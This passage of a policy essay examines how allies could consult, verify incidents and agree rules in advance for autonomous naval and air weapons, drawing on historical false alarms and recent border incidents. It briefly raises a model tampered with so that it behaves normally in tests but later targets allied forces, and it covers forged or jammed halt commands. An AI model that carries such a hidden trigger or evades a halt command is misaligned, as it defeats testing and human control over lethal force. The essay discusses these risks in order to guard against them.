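The risk of losing forces while waiting is mainly an objection to delaying defence, and exempting interception removes most of it. The objection still applies when the only sure way to stop a missile is to destroy it before launch. Falcone and colleagues can cite simulations in which hundreds of American land-based missiles survive a first strike, so the United States could accept the risk of waiting. A frigate within range of a shore battery has no such reserve. If it cannot move away in time, its only protection is the power to shorten the window, and allies should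 expect governments to use that power.

Compliance is easier to check for retaliation than for defence. B and C would know if A's bombs fell before 5:20, but checking a five-second pause would require access to the weapon's logs, and a logged approval doesn't prove that anybody thought about the decision. In the scenario that opens ARI's explainer, an officer has time to read only the machine's confidence score, and the system logs her approval. Ministers could give a decision equally little thought during a 45-minute call. The problem is worse if A relies on a model for advice because, as Fujimoto and Benz observe, nobody yet has a method of verifying whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Allies can verify that A waited and handed over its data, but not that it kept an open mind.

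Leaders will also be tempted to waive the rule, and the exception for lack of time in NATO's Athens Guidelines shows how a promise to consult can become optional. A window could at least make such an exception harder to use. A leader who shortened it would have to sign the decision, send allies the reason before the strike, and defend the decision in a later review. These requirements would not stop a government that had already decided to strike, as Washington had before it attacked Iran. But after an incident like the sinking, Ally A may not know what its own boat did, and the window would give its leaders a respectable reason to wait when voters and commanders are pressing them to hit back.

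## Shared verification: agreeing on what happened

An assessment window gives allies time to examine evidence, but they may still disagree about what the evidence proves. They can narrow the disagreement by dividing "what happened" into four findings, which support different decisions and take different lengths of time to reach.

### Four findings

The event finding establishes that something happened, and where and when. The cause finding identifies what caused the harm, such as a torpedo, a software fault or a false radar position. The responsibility finding identifies who controlled the weapon, and the intent finding establishes whether they meant it to do what it did.

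In the strait, the allies can confirm the event within minutes because the patrol vessel has disappeared from their radar. Establishing the cause requires the boat's records and Ally B's radar data, which specialists may need days to analyse fully. Ally A appears responsible because it owns the boat, though an intruder who fed false data into the network would share that responsibility. The time needed to establish intent varies by party. Ally A learns almost at once that no minister or admiral ordered the sinking, but the coastal state may never believe it.

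Allies can act on some findings before they have the others. Ally A needs to know only that the event happened to start a rescue and order its other boats to hold fire, but it needs to know the cause before it sends them out again. Allies should establish responsibility, and usually intent, before bombing another country, since punishing an accident achieves little. NATO members treated responsibility and intent as separate findings after a missile fell in Poland in November 2022.

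### Testing for strategic significance

Few incidents justify waking ministers and specialists in three capitals. To pick out the strategically significant ones, allies could apply a two-part test from the position of the state most likely to misread the event:

- Could that state reasonably mistake the event for an attack, or for preparation for one?
- Could it use force or raise its nuclear alert before anyone corrected the mistake?

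An event that meets both conditions counts as strategically significant.

| Event | Could a state mistake it for an attack? | Could it act before the correction? | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missile crashes in an ally's village and kills two people | Yes | Yes, because the public will expect a quick answer | Yes |
| A weather satellite fails | Hardly | No | No |
| An early-warning satellite fails during a crisis | Yes, because an attacker might blind it first | Yes, because its loss leaves less warning of a launch | Yes |
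| A stray drone falls in a field | Possibly | Unlikely | No |
| A stray drone approaches a nuclear bomber base | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The satellite and the drone each appear twice because the same failure can be trivial or dangerous depending on where and when it happens. Physical damage is a poor guide to how serious an incident is. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), an American radar picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit in October 1979, and the warning system reported a missile launch and a point of impact. Nothing had hit anyone, but senior officers had to confer about a possible attack.

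Such a broad test will produce many false alarms, which allies can tolerate if the first check is quick. American missile warning worked this way. In 1979, duty officers held 78 short conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, in addition to 1,544 routine ones. Between the start of 1979 and the senators' report in October 1980, only four events led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. No event had ever reached the final stage, a missile attack conference with the president.

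### Two kinds of sensor

American missile warning also has a well-established rule that officers confirm an event by looking for evidence from two kinds of sensor that detect different physical effects. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's motor, and ground radars then track the missile as a solid object. Sunlight on a cloud can resemble a rocket motor to a satellite, but a radar won't detect a missile there. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that the American system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected a potential threat.

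The rule helped on 9 November 1979, when computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack, as did screens at the Pentagon and the bomber force's headquarters. According to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, at least ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. Meanwhile, officers checked the raw satellite data and contacted the radar stations, and neither showed any missiles. The satellite check came after about six minutes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015).

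A simulated attack had entered the live warning system. The press reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. Test software had somehow sent its data to the live displays, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Officers ruled out an attack within minutes, but they never fully established the cause.

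On 3 June 1980 the bomber command's screens showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later they showed more. Crews ran to their bombers and started the engines. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why every command post rejected the data within minutes: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. A faulty chip was putting twos in place of zeros in messages that should have reported no missiles. NORAD had no display of what it was sending out, so its staff could not see the error.

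The disagreement between screens helped expose the 1980 error. In 1979 the three screens had agreed, which made the false attack look more convincing, but they were all showing data from NORAD's computers and so provided no more evidence than one screen would have.

Checking the sensors did not prevent every risky step. In June 1980 an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. The bomber command afterwards told its duty officer to check NORAD's messages against data straight from the sensors, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. Moscow also paid attention to such alerts, and after the 1979 false alarm the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Jimmy Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

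The Soviet Union had its own false alarm in September 1983, when sunlight reflected from high clouds caused its new satellites to report several American missile launches. The officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, did not pass the warning on, reasoning that nobody would start a war with only five missiles. Forden warns that the outcome might have been different if the satellites had reported hundreds. The Soviet Union apparently launched more satellites to watch the missile fields from a second angle, which was a sensible precaution against sunlight but still relied on the same kind of sensor.

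In the strait, Ally B's radar and a camera on A's boat could together confirm where the patrol vessel was. The boat's target track could not confirm the radar data, because it came from that radar. Sensors are also much better at showing what happened than what a captain or a programmer intended.

### How states share warning data

Under NATO's shared early warning arrangements, the United States passes on satellite warnings of ballistic missile launches, with estimates of where each missile came from and where it will land. Allies receive these warnings quickly but mostly in processed form, so they could not check the raw data as American officers did in 1979.

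The United States, Japan and South Korea began exchanging missile warning data in real time in December 2023. Japan and South Korea gain from this because the Earth's curvature hides part of a North Korean missile's flight from each country's radars. The two countries still sometimes publish different figures. In April 2024, South Korea said one missile had flown about 600 kilometres, and Japan said 650. The gap mattered little for a missile that fell in the sea, but a similar gap could matter for one that fell near a border.

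Neither arrangement covers the records of an ally's own weapons. Both also depend on trust, as American and Russian efforts to share missile-warning data illustrate. Officers from the two countries watched warning data together in Colorado for a few weeks around New Year 2000, when both governments feared computer failures. In June 2000, Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to open a centre in Moscow where American and Russian officers would exchange data on missile launches. It never opened, partly because the governments could not settle who would pay taxes and bear liability for it.

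Forden's more basic objection to the Moscow centre is that Russia would never have believed that the United States would pass on warning of its own attack, so an empty screen there would have reassured nobody. Allies are in a better position because they do not expect to attack one another. But Ally A has a similar conflict of interest after the sinking, since its own data may show that it was at fault.

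The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna addresses the problem of agreeing on what happened by sending all its member states the same results. Its stations record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and low-frequency sound in the air. The treaty has not entered into force, but the network already operates. CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis* gives the times for its automatic lists. The organisation has aimed to publish the reviewed bulletin within about ten days and plans to cut this to two once the treaty is in force.

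| Result | Time after the stations record the data | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| First automatic list | Within 1 hour | None |
| Second automatic list, with more stations | Within 4 hours | None |
| Third automatic list, with late data | Within 6 hours | None |
| Reviewed bulletin | About 10 days at present | Analysts check every event |

During the review, analysts discard false events and separate signals that the software wrongly combined, and the number of events that qualify for further attention falls by about half. They also find events the software missed. According to CTBTO's *Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts* (2023), about 20 percent of the events in the analysts' first bulletin were not on the third automatic list.

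Member states then decide for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test. Allies could divide the work in the same way, with a joint technical team reporting on the event and its cause, and governments judging responsibility and intent. But the team would lack the Vienna analysts' practice. Qorbani, in a presentation for the organisation, counts 760,000 events in its reviewed bulletins over 25 years. Allies might have a handful of serious incidents involving autonomous weapons in that time, so their team would need to rehearse on invented incidents.

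### Przewodów, Wyryki and the Cheonan

On 15 November 2022, during a large Russian attack on Ukraine, a missile killed two men in the Polish village of Przewodów. Early news reports, citing an American intelligence official, blamed Russian missiles. Within hours, President Joe Biden said that the trajectory made a launch from Russia unlikely. By the next day, Poland's president and NATO's Secretary General had both said that it was probably a Ukrainian air defence missile that had gone astray.

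Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, at first insisted that the missile was not Ukrainian. In September 2023 the newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported that experts working for Polish prosecutors had identified it as a Ukrainian S-300, and that Ukraine had not helped the inquiry. The provisional finding, made more than ten months earlier, had been enough to remove any case for retaliating against Russia.

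NATO's Secretary General also said that Russia bore ultimate responsibility, because Ukraine was defending itself against a Russian attack. That is a fair political judgement, but it does not establish who fired the missile. A joint finding should state who fired and who bears political responsibility separately, because otherwise an ally may misunderstand which conclusion it has endorsed.

Poland had more trouble establishing what happened after about 20 Russian drones crossed its border on the night of 9–10 September 2025. Initial reports were that a drone had destroyed the roof of a house in the village of Wyryki. Two days later, a Polish deputy foreign minister showed the UN Security Council photographs that included the damaged house. On 16 September, Rzeczpospolita reported that a missile from a Polish F-16 had hit the house after a guidance failure. The minister in charge of coordinating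 the intelligence services then said that everything indicated it was a missile from a Polish aircraft. Prime Minister Donald Tusk argued that Russia was to blame for the damage because it had sent the drones.

The mistake did not undermine the main accusation, since Polish and allied forces had tracked Russian drones and shot some down. But it gave Moscow an easy way to question the rest of Poland's evidence. Warsaw could have avoided this by telling allies it had confirmed the incursion but did not yet know what hit the house.

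South Korea took much longer to explain the loss of its warship Cheonan, which broke apart and sank near the sea border with North Korea on 26 March 2010, killing 46 sailors. The government brought in experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden, and salvage crews raised the wreck. On 15 May a trawler recovered parts of a torpedo from the seabed. Five days later, the investigators announced that a North Korean torpedo had sunk the ship.

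The foreign experts made the result harder to dismiss as a South Korean accusation, but governments still disagreed about it. North Korea denied the attack, Russia sent its own team and did not endorse the result, and in July the UN Security Council condemned the attack without naming an attacker. Sweden's experts endorsed only the findings relevant to their own work. Allies could do the same, so that a government can support a technical result without accepting everything that others infer from it.

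### Benghazi, November 2026

Russia's accusation against Albania, a NATO member, shows how responsibility for an attack can remain partly in dispute even when the attacker is known. On 22 November 2026, Ukrainian sea drones sank the Russian corvette Merkury in the Libyan port of Benghazi and hit a cargo ship nearby. Ukraine said it had carried out the attack, but other governments still had reason to ask where the drones were launched from, because Russia might hold that country responsible too.

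Conflicting accounts of where the sea drones were launched appeared within two days. In *Did Ukraine Use A Mothership To Launch Its Sea Drone Attack*, Altman and Rogoway (2026) report that Libyan officials pointed to a base in Libya, while Ukraine's security service said a "mother ship" had launched them. Altman and Rogoway think a ship was more likely than not, but note that Ukraine would have good reason to mislead. The claim that the drones came from Albania originated with a social media account that cited one unnamed source (The Dispute Index, *Russia says Benghazi sea drones came from Albania; Albania denies it*, 2026). Albania's foreign ministry rejected the claim the next day and said nobody had offered verifiable proof (Anadolu, *Shqipëria hedh poshtë pretendimet*, 2026).

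Russia took up the claim on 2 December, saying that the drones had come from the Albanian coast and that Ukrainian personnel, deployed in western Libya alongside troops from NATO countries, had guided them to their targets. Reuters' *Russia says Ukraine used Albanian coast for attacks on Russian vessels* (2026) notes that Russia gave no evidence that these personnel had guided the drones. Russia also demanded explanations and guarantees from Albania and the Libyan government in Tripoli, according to Xinhua's *Russia seeks explanations from Albania, Libya over alleged role* (2026). Albania repeated its denial.

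The Libyan National Army, which controls Benghazi, said it had decoded the autopilot data of a drone that survived the attack, the Russian news site BFM.ru reported on 7 December. Kurunç's *Të dhënat e një droni detar të kapur* (2026) describes the route that the Libyan outlet AlMarsad derived from the data, from the Dnipro river near Kyiv to the Albanian coast and on to Benghazi. Albania replied that the images did not prove a launch from its port of Vlora, according to 24 Orë's *Pamjet nuk provojnë nisjen nga Vlora* (2026).

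Even a genuine log might not support the accusation. Positions near Albania would fit a launch from the shore or from a passing ship, and they could not show that Albania's government knew. The entry near Kyiv may come from a factory test, in which case the log covers earlier journeys as well as the attack. The Libyan force holding the drone has close ties to Moscow, and outsiders cannot tell from published images whether anyone has edited the data.

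NATO governments could compare a full copy of the file with coastal radar, satellite images and shipping records. Ukraine could help Albania more directly by disclosing where its ship was, but that would expose a method Ukraine may want to use again. Keeping the location secret makes it harder for Albania to establish what happened.

| Incident | Event | Cause | Responsibility | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
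| Przewodów, 2022 | Within hours | Probable by the next day, expert result reported after 10 months | Ukraine fired the missile, by the Polish experts' account | An accident |
| Wyryki, 2025 | By morning | Probable after about a week | A Polish jet fired the missile, by the minister's account | An accident |
| Cheonan, 2010 | Same night | 55 days | 55 days, and North Korea still denies it | Inferred from the use of a torpedo |
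| Benghazi, 2026 | Same day | Same day | Ukraine within a day, Albania's alleged role unresolved after 15 days | Deliberate |

In all four cases, governments knew within a day that something serious had happened. Most of the delay was over cause and responsibility. The specialists in the strait have 35 minutes, which would be enough only for provisional findings on either. Allies should therefore ask for provisional findings with a stated level of confidence, and correct them openly afterwards.

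### What AI changes

Saltini and colleagues expect AI to enter American missile warning mainly through data fusion, the combining of readings from many sensors into one picture. Fusion could filter out false alarms and confirm real threats faster. It could also weaken the two-sensor rule. If software merges the radar and satellite data before an officer sees either, a fault in that software can make both appear to show a missile.

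Suppose, using invented figures, that each of two sensors gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. If they fail independently, both will do so on the same night about once in a million nights. Now suppose one program processes both feeds and makes a false missile appear in both on one night in 10,000. Double false alarms become about 100 times as frequent, although the sensors are no worse. Three allies who use the same program would probably all see the missile and could mistake their agreement for confirmation.

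Allies can also disagree when they trust the same result. Let *p* be the probability that an event was a deliberate attack, *M* the cost of failing to respond to a real attack, and *F* the cost of responding to a false one. Responding makes sense if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which gives

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Ally B has a frigate within range of the coastal state's missiles and may think that a missed attack would be three times as bad as a false alarm. It would therefore respond if the probability of an attack were above 25 percent. Ally C fears for its port if a war starts by mistake and may think that a false alarm would be three times as bad as a missed attack, so it would want a probability above 75 percent. If the shared system reports 60 percent, B will call the event an attack and C will not. More data might not help them, because they disagree about which error is worse.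 They would do better to agree on the probability first and then argue openly about the threshold.

The 60 percent figure may be misleading. A confidence score of 60 percent is a usable probability only if the model is right about 60 percent of the time when it reports that score. Engineers can check this for common objects such as fishing boats, but they have few examples of patrol vessels that turn suddenly towards an allied force.

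Tampering with one ally's sensor data is another problem. The simulated attack of 1979 was an accident, but it shows how realistic false data can look. NORAD responded to the June 1980 failures partly by adding error checks to its messages. These checks catch random faults, but an intruder can alter a message and recalculate the check. A digital signature protects better against changes made after signing because it requires a secret key. But if jamming has already given the sensor a false position, the system will sign that position. Allies therefore need a second source outside the network, such as a commercial satellite image or an officer with binoculars.

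### The records an ally would have to release

Allies B and C would need several kinds of records from A, all timed by the same clock, to establish why the boat fired. The list below is a proposal, as no published alliance agreement appears to require an ally to release these records.

| Record | What it would help to establish | Why Ally A might withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon log, with the operating mode and the time of each shot | Whether a person or the boat chose to fire | It reveals reaction times and rules for opening fire |
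| Raw radar, video and position data | Where the patrol vessel was and how it moved | It reveals what the sensors can and cannot detect |
| Software version, settings, classifications and confidence scores | Whether the system misidentified the vessel | An enemy could learn how to fool it |
| Operators' screens, orders and messages | What people knew and who approved the settings | It could expose officers to prosecution |
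| Data received from allies, with signatures | Whether B's radar or an intruder supplied a false position | It reveals weak points in the network |
| Recent updates and repairs | Whether a change introduced the fault | It may embarrass the manufacturer or breach its contract |

Most of these reasons are legitimate. If Ally A's enemies learned that its boats misread a certain kind of turn, they could provoke another sinking or slip past the boats. Avoiding embarrassment is a weaker reason, but B and C cannot tell which concern led A to refuse.

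Full logs may also fail to explain why the boat fired. They can show that the software classified the patrol vessel as an attacker with 91 percent confidence, but modern image and radar classifiers do not produce reliable explanations of their outputs. Specialists would have to replay the recorded data through the same version of the software, then change one input at a time. If the boat holds fire in the replay once they correct B's radar position, the wrong position was probably the cause.

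A replay could get around some of the secrecy. Cleared specialists from B and C could watch it at A's facility, choose which inputs to change, and take away only the results. A would keep its software, and B and C would not have to rely on A's summary. This would take days, so it suits the final finding better than the ministers' call at 4:35.

In the first hour, Ally A could send a digital fingerprint of each record, a short code calculated from the file. The code reveals almost nothing about the contents, but any later change to the file would produce a different code. A could then take time to decide what to release without B and C suspecting it of rewriting the log. A could still leave out an inconvenient file or alter one before calculating its code. To reduce these risks, the allies could agree beforehand on which files each weapon must produce and have the boat calculate the codes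 automatically.

Ally A has little incentive to accept any of this after a sinking, when the records may incriminate it. Ally C could ask for this much earlier, as a condition of letting the boats use its port.

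## Rules agreed in advance for machines and commanders

Before Ally C opens its port, it can bargain over records and also over what the boats may attack without a human order, who can stop them, and what A's officers may do before they call their own capital. Settling these questions in peacetime is the main alternative to consulting in a crisis.

Besides delegated authority, such agreements involve rules of engagement and national caveats. Rules of engagement are the orders specifying when military units may use force. National caveats are limits a government places on its own troops or aircraft when it lends them to an allied commander.

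### NATO's air defences

NATO members agree on the alliance's rules of engagement by consensus and keep them confidential. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe, currently the American general Alexus Grynkewich, carries them out, but each government can use its own forces under its own rules. Defense One (2025) reports that Poland promised to shoot down drones with or without NATO's permission, while some other members had legal limits or needed political approval first.

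The NATO-led force in Afghanistan operated for more than a decade under dozens of caveats, and defence officials complained that these made command "unnecessarily complicated", according to DroneXL (2026). In RUSI's *NATO agonizes over leaky air defenses while Russian threat grows* (2025), Oana Lungescu, a former NATO spokesperson, makes the narrower request that SACEUR know clearly what the limits are for air defence. Her complaint seems the better one, because a caveat becomes a serious problem when it surfaces with a drone two minutes from a town. A caveat that the commander already knows about is a form of early consultation, since the government has said in advance what it will not do.

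Governments began to loosen the system after Russia's incursions in September 2025. The next month, defence chiefs were drafting common guidelines for engaging Russian aircraft based on their weapons and course, Kohanets reports in *NATO Could Soon Let Allies Shoot Down Russian Jets Without Warning*. In June 2026, NATO members were considering a proposal to give SACEUR more freedom to move air defences between countries and set alert levels, according to NV's *NATO mulls elevating command authority to shoot down drones*.

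At their summit in Ankara in July, the allies agreed to turn Baltic Air Policing, under which their jets had patrolled since 2004, into an air defence mission. European Pravda's *NATO to expand Baltic air policing mission* (2026) says that the new mandate includes authority to destroy objects that threaten Baltic airspace. Großwald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission* explains that, under this mandate, SACEUR holds the authority to fire and delegates it to the pilot through an air operations centre at Uedem, in Germany. Governments may still attach caveats to their own jets, and nobody had announced a starting date. The Baltic leaders' announcements do not show whether SACEUR received the wider powers over equipment and alerts.

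The change partly reflected existing practice. Latvia's defence minister said that NATO's command had already decided to shoot down the drone over Latvia on 8 June.

Großwald argues that NATO now considers hesitation the greater danger, and that a misidentification over Vilnius would be the fault of NATO's military command, not of a national government. The second point is doubtful, because if a French jet shot down an airliner over Lithuania, the public would demand answers from the French and Lithuanian governments as well as from SACEUR.

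The decision to shoot down a drone is suitable for delegation because nobody is on board, while shooting down a Russian fighter over Estonia could kill its pilot and lead Moscow to retaliate. Grynkewich has called shooting down an uncrewed drone a "much easier decision". Allies could let their pilots decide whether to shoot down drones, but require a call to a more senior officer before anyone fires on a crewed aircraft that is not attacking.

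### What the American directive requires

NATO's rules mainly cover when people may fire. The United States also has a policy on weapons that can fire by themselves, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. A former Pentagon official recalls in War on the Rocks that many people there wrongly took the 2012 version for a ban. The current directive permits autonomous weapons under certain conditions. The table applies some of these conditions to the strait, assuming Ally A is the United States.

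| Requirement in the directive | What it would mean for the boats |
|---|---|
| The design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Officers must understand and control the settings, but need not approve each shot |
| Realistic tests, including against an enemy's countermeasures | Tests with vessels that turn suddenly and with false radar positions |
| Attacks must stay within the time and area that commanders intend | A fixed patrol area and an end time, beyond which a boat must stop or ask an operator |
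| Relevant staff must be able to audit the technology and its data | Usable records after the sinking |
| Three senior officials approve the weapon before formal development, and again before use | Possibly none, because of an exemption for defensive weapons |

A weapon does not need senior approval if an operator supervises it, it engages only "materiel" targets (broadly, equipment), and it is used to defend uncrewed vessels or to defend crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. Ally A could say its boats met these conditions. A critic could reply that a patrol vessel with eleven sailors aboard is more than equipment. The testing rules would apply either way. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review for urgent military need.

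The directive lists jamming, false signals and human error among the causes of failure, and requires designers to reduce the chance and consequences of all of them. If an intruder had fed the boat a false position, the sinking would still fall under A's own rules. But those rules give B and C no rights. They bind only American defence bodies, deal with foreign partners only through sales and transfers, and provide for a working group consisting only of American government staff.

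The 2023 text may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The memorandum calls for both removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and rigorous testing, so it does not show which safeguards would change.

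Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week later, worried that a host country might withdraw access to its bases or airspace if a hastily fielded weapon killed its civilians. That risk gives an adversary a reason to provoke such an accident. Gallego also asked whether allies had received briefings on autonomous weapons in their territory, and how often. Annual revisions make the frequency of briefings more important, because an ally briefed one year could be relying on obsolete rules the next.

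Written rules are imperfect evidence of what a weapon will do. A congressional watchdog reported in October that some Pentagon AI projects do not closely follow the department's own guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026).

### Decision support

If an officer had approved the shot on a computer's recommendation, much of the directive might not have applied. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways criticise the directive for leaving out decision-support software, which they argue shapes a decision before a person begins to make it. An enemy could feed the software false data, or tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but later identifies allied forces as targets.

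The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that suggest targets to an operator or put selected targets in order. Software that does this would therefore be covered if it were built into a boat's weapon system. A separate planning system such as Maven would probably not be covered, because the directive excludes systems that are not weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system.

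Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House committee's bill that would extend the directive to mission planning. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control.

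Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one accountable person for each engagement, keep logs that make the software's outputs explainable and auditable, and have operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage. The first two measures would help allies most, because after an incident they would know whom to question and which records to request. Reviewing every target at every stage would be hard to sustain at the pace of the first day's strikes on Iran.

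### Similar words, different rules

Other allies describe human control in much the same language. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, compares their published standards.

| Country or body | Published standard |
|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
| United Kingdom | "Appropriate human oversight", with human involvement that suits the context |
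| NATO | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility |
| Australia | Lawful use, agreed values and proportionate controls, but no standard yet for a commander acting on an AI recommendation |

All of these rest on the same law of war. The Cove describes the American, British and NATO versions as closely related, with differences in procedures, training and record-keeping. The British standard, JSP 936 (2024), uses the term "oversight" where the American one uses "judgement". One navy might think an officer exercises judgement by choosing a category of target before the patrol, while another might think oversight requires someone to watch each engagement and be ready to stop it. Neither reading is obviously wrong, and the wording alone does not determine when a boat will fire.

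If all three allies in the strait had brought autonomous boats and the patrol vessel turned towards them at speed, A's boat would fire, B's would refer the decision to an operator, and C's would hold fire because C's government forbids its boats to attack crewed vessels. The coastal state would see three reactions from one formation, which would surprise the three commanders just as much if they had never compared settings.

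The same problem arises with decision-support software in an imagined scenario from the article on The Cove. An Australian commander has 90 seconds to approve a strike recommended by a partner's software, which is too little time to compare two countries' policies. The commander asks a legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" The strike goes well, but only because the commander invents a sound procedure on the spot. According to the article, Australians in practice follow whatever standard the partner has built into the tool, although they remain answerable under Australian law. The article is one practitioner's account rather than official doctrine.

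### When one navy operates another's craft

Australia, Britain and the United States, partners in the AUKUS security pact, already face this problem in practice at sea. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, describes their exercises in *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (Global Security Review, 2026). In February 2026, more than 200 people from the three countries gathered on Australia's east coast for an exercise called Maritime Big Play. They tested about 30 autonomous capabilities and used one of them, an attack drone that destroys itself when it hits its target, in a live strike. In earlier exercises in the series, the three navies showed they could control one another's autonomous craft.

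Oktenli says the programme is moving towards shared command software and a common technical baseline. That would let an Australian operator steer an American boat, but it would not establish whose rules apply.

The American directive applies to American organisations more than to American hardware. It covers the design of weapons and their use by the US armed forces, so an American operator controlling an Australian boat would still have to obey it. If an Australian took control of an American boat, the directive would have shaped the boat's design and the Pentagon's approval of any transfer, but Australian law would govern the operator's decision to use the boat.

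When one country owns a weapon and another operates it, both countries' rules may apply to a single shot. The owner decides what the software can do, the operator decides whether to use it, and the force commander may add limits to both. Following the strictest rule at each point would be safest, but it would slow the whole force to the pace of its most cautious member. The operator can obey the owner's limits only if the owner has disclosed them.

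Suppose an officer from Ally B was controlling Ally A's boat when it sank the patrol vessel. Each ally could blame the other in good faith, because B chose the patrol area and A wrote the software that misclassified a turn as an attack. A short handover record would help, listing the software version, the settings, the limits set by each government, and the minute when control passed. Both allies should have a duty to notify C, since otherwise each might assume the other had done it.

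### Oktenli's proposals

Oktenli argues that an ally's machine could drag the United States into an escalation that Washington never chose, before anyone had time to consult. He also thinks that an adversary could test a combined force to learn which members' systems react and which hesitate. He proposes that allies adopt:

- published national authority profiles, which would state what a country's systems may engage, when they must ask a person, and how someone can recall them
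- a common, tested way to halt any system in a combined force, whichever country owns it
- an autonomy annex to consultations on extended deterrence, to settle in advance how allies report, review and, where necessary, reverse what their machines do

These are one researcher's views, and no government appears to have adopted them. The profiles address Lungescu's complaint about unclear caveats. With them, B and C would have known before the patrol that A's boats could fire on a category of craft. The annex would build on arrangements like the guidelines that the United States and Japan agreed in 2024. However, the word "reverse" overstates what allies can do, since recalling a boat would not bring back the eleven sailors.

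### An adversary that reads the profiles

Oktenli warns that visibly different national rules would show adversaries where an alliance hesitates, yet proposes publishing those rules. If A published a profile showing that its boats fire on any craft that comes within 800 metres at more than 25 knots, the coastal state could harass the force all night at 24 knots. It could also send a cheap crewed boat past the limit to provoke the kind of deadly incident that Gallego fears.

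Secrecy would protect the numbers only for a while, since an adversary can learn many of them by probing. Publishing some rules also has benefits. A public promise that boats will not fire first on a crewed vessel gives the other side less reason to shoot at them, as CNAS has suggested for autonomous ships generally.

The allies could therefore publish the promises and share the thresholds only with one another. Commanders would get the full profile, including its date and software version, and test it together before a patrol. Oktenli mainly wants coalition commanders to be able to rely on one another's rules, and they can do that without the public reading them.

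### A halt command that is jammed or forged

At 3:30 a.m. Ally A orders its remaining boats to hold fire. If the coastal state is jamming the radio link, a boat that stops only when ordered will keep searching for targets. Permission to fire could instead expire unless it is renewed by radio every five minutes. A jammed boat would then have to stop attacking within five minutes, although at 40 knots it could travel about six kilometres first.

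Stopping when contact is lost protects the next patrol vessel but may expose the frigate, because an enemy could jam the boats and then attack. The right default depends on the weapon's job. A system that only shoots down incoming missiles should keep working when it loses contact, whereas one that can sink crewed vessels should stop. The American directive allows this choice. It tells designers to reduce unintended attacks to an acceptable level and states that this does not mean never engaging.

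A forged command is harder to deal with. Digital signatures would let the boats reject messages from anyone without a valid key, and a time stamp would let them reject a genuine order that an enemy had recorded and sent again later. But if three navies hold keys that can halt every boat, a thief needs to steal only from the navy that guards its keys least carefully. A false halt could leave the force undefended for some minutes, but a false order to resume firing could start a war. Any ally should therefore be able to halt a boat, but rearming it should require both the owner's key and the force commander's.

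Countries that own autonomous weapons may resist even a halt command shared with allies. The American memorandum of June 2026 seeks to ensure that no company or adversary can disable a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. It does not mention allies, so it leaves room for a shared command, but a government worried that a supplier could disable its systems may be reluctant to give a foreign navy that ability.

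### An event that nobody foresaw

Rules agreed in peacetime cover only the situations their drafters imagined. They may not account for a vessel racing towards the force to rescue a drowning sailor, which looks much like one making an attack run. Allies could require an autonomous boat to refer any unfamiliar situation to a person, but this helps only if its software can detect that the situation is unfamiliar. If the software calculates a 91 percent chance that a patrol vessel's turn is an attack, it does not classify the turn as unfamiliar.

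Simple limits work even when the software is wrong with high confidence. The allies could restrict each boat to an area and a number of hours, as the American directive's rule on time and place suggests. They could also require each boat to hold fire after one engagement until a person renews its permission. That second limit would not have saved the eleven sailors, but it would have made another sinking by the same boat much less likely. The other boats would need to stop too, because they run the same software.

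The limit would do the most harm in a real attack by many small craft, because each defending boat would stop after its first shot and wait. Commanders could lift the limit once officers had confirmed such an attack. They would not have to wait for ministers, because the decision would fall within the force's own defence.

### What is left to discuss in the crisis

If the three allies had agreed on all this before the patrol, A's boats would have stopped without a telephone call, and B's captain could have shot down missiles under existing authority. The ministers could then have used their 45 minutes to decide whether to bomb the shore battery. The allies cannot settle that question in a profile, because the answer depends on why the boat fired, what the coastal state is likely to do next, and how much risk each government will accept.

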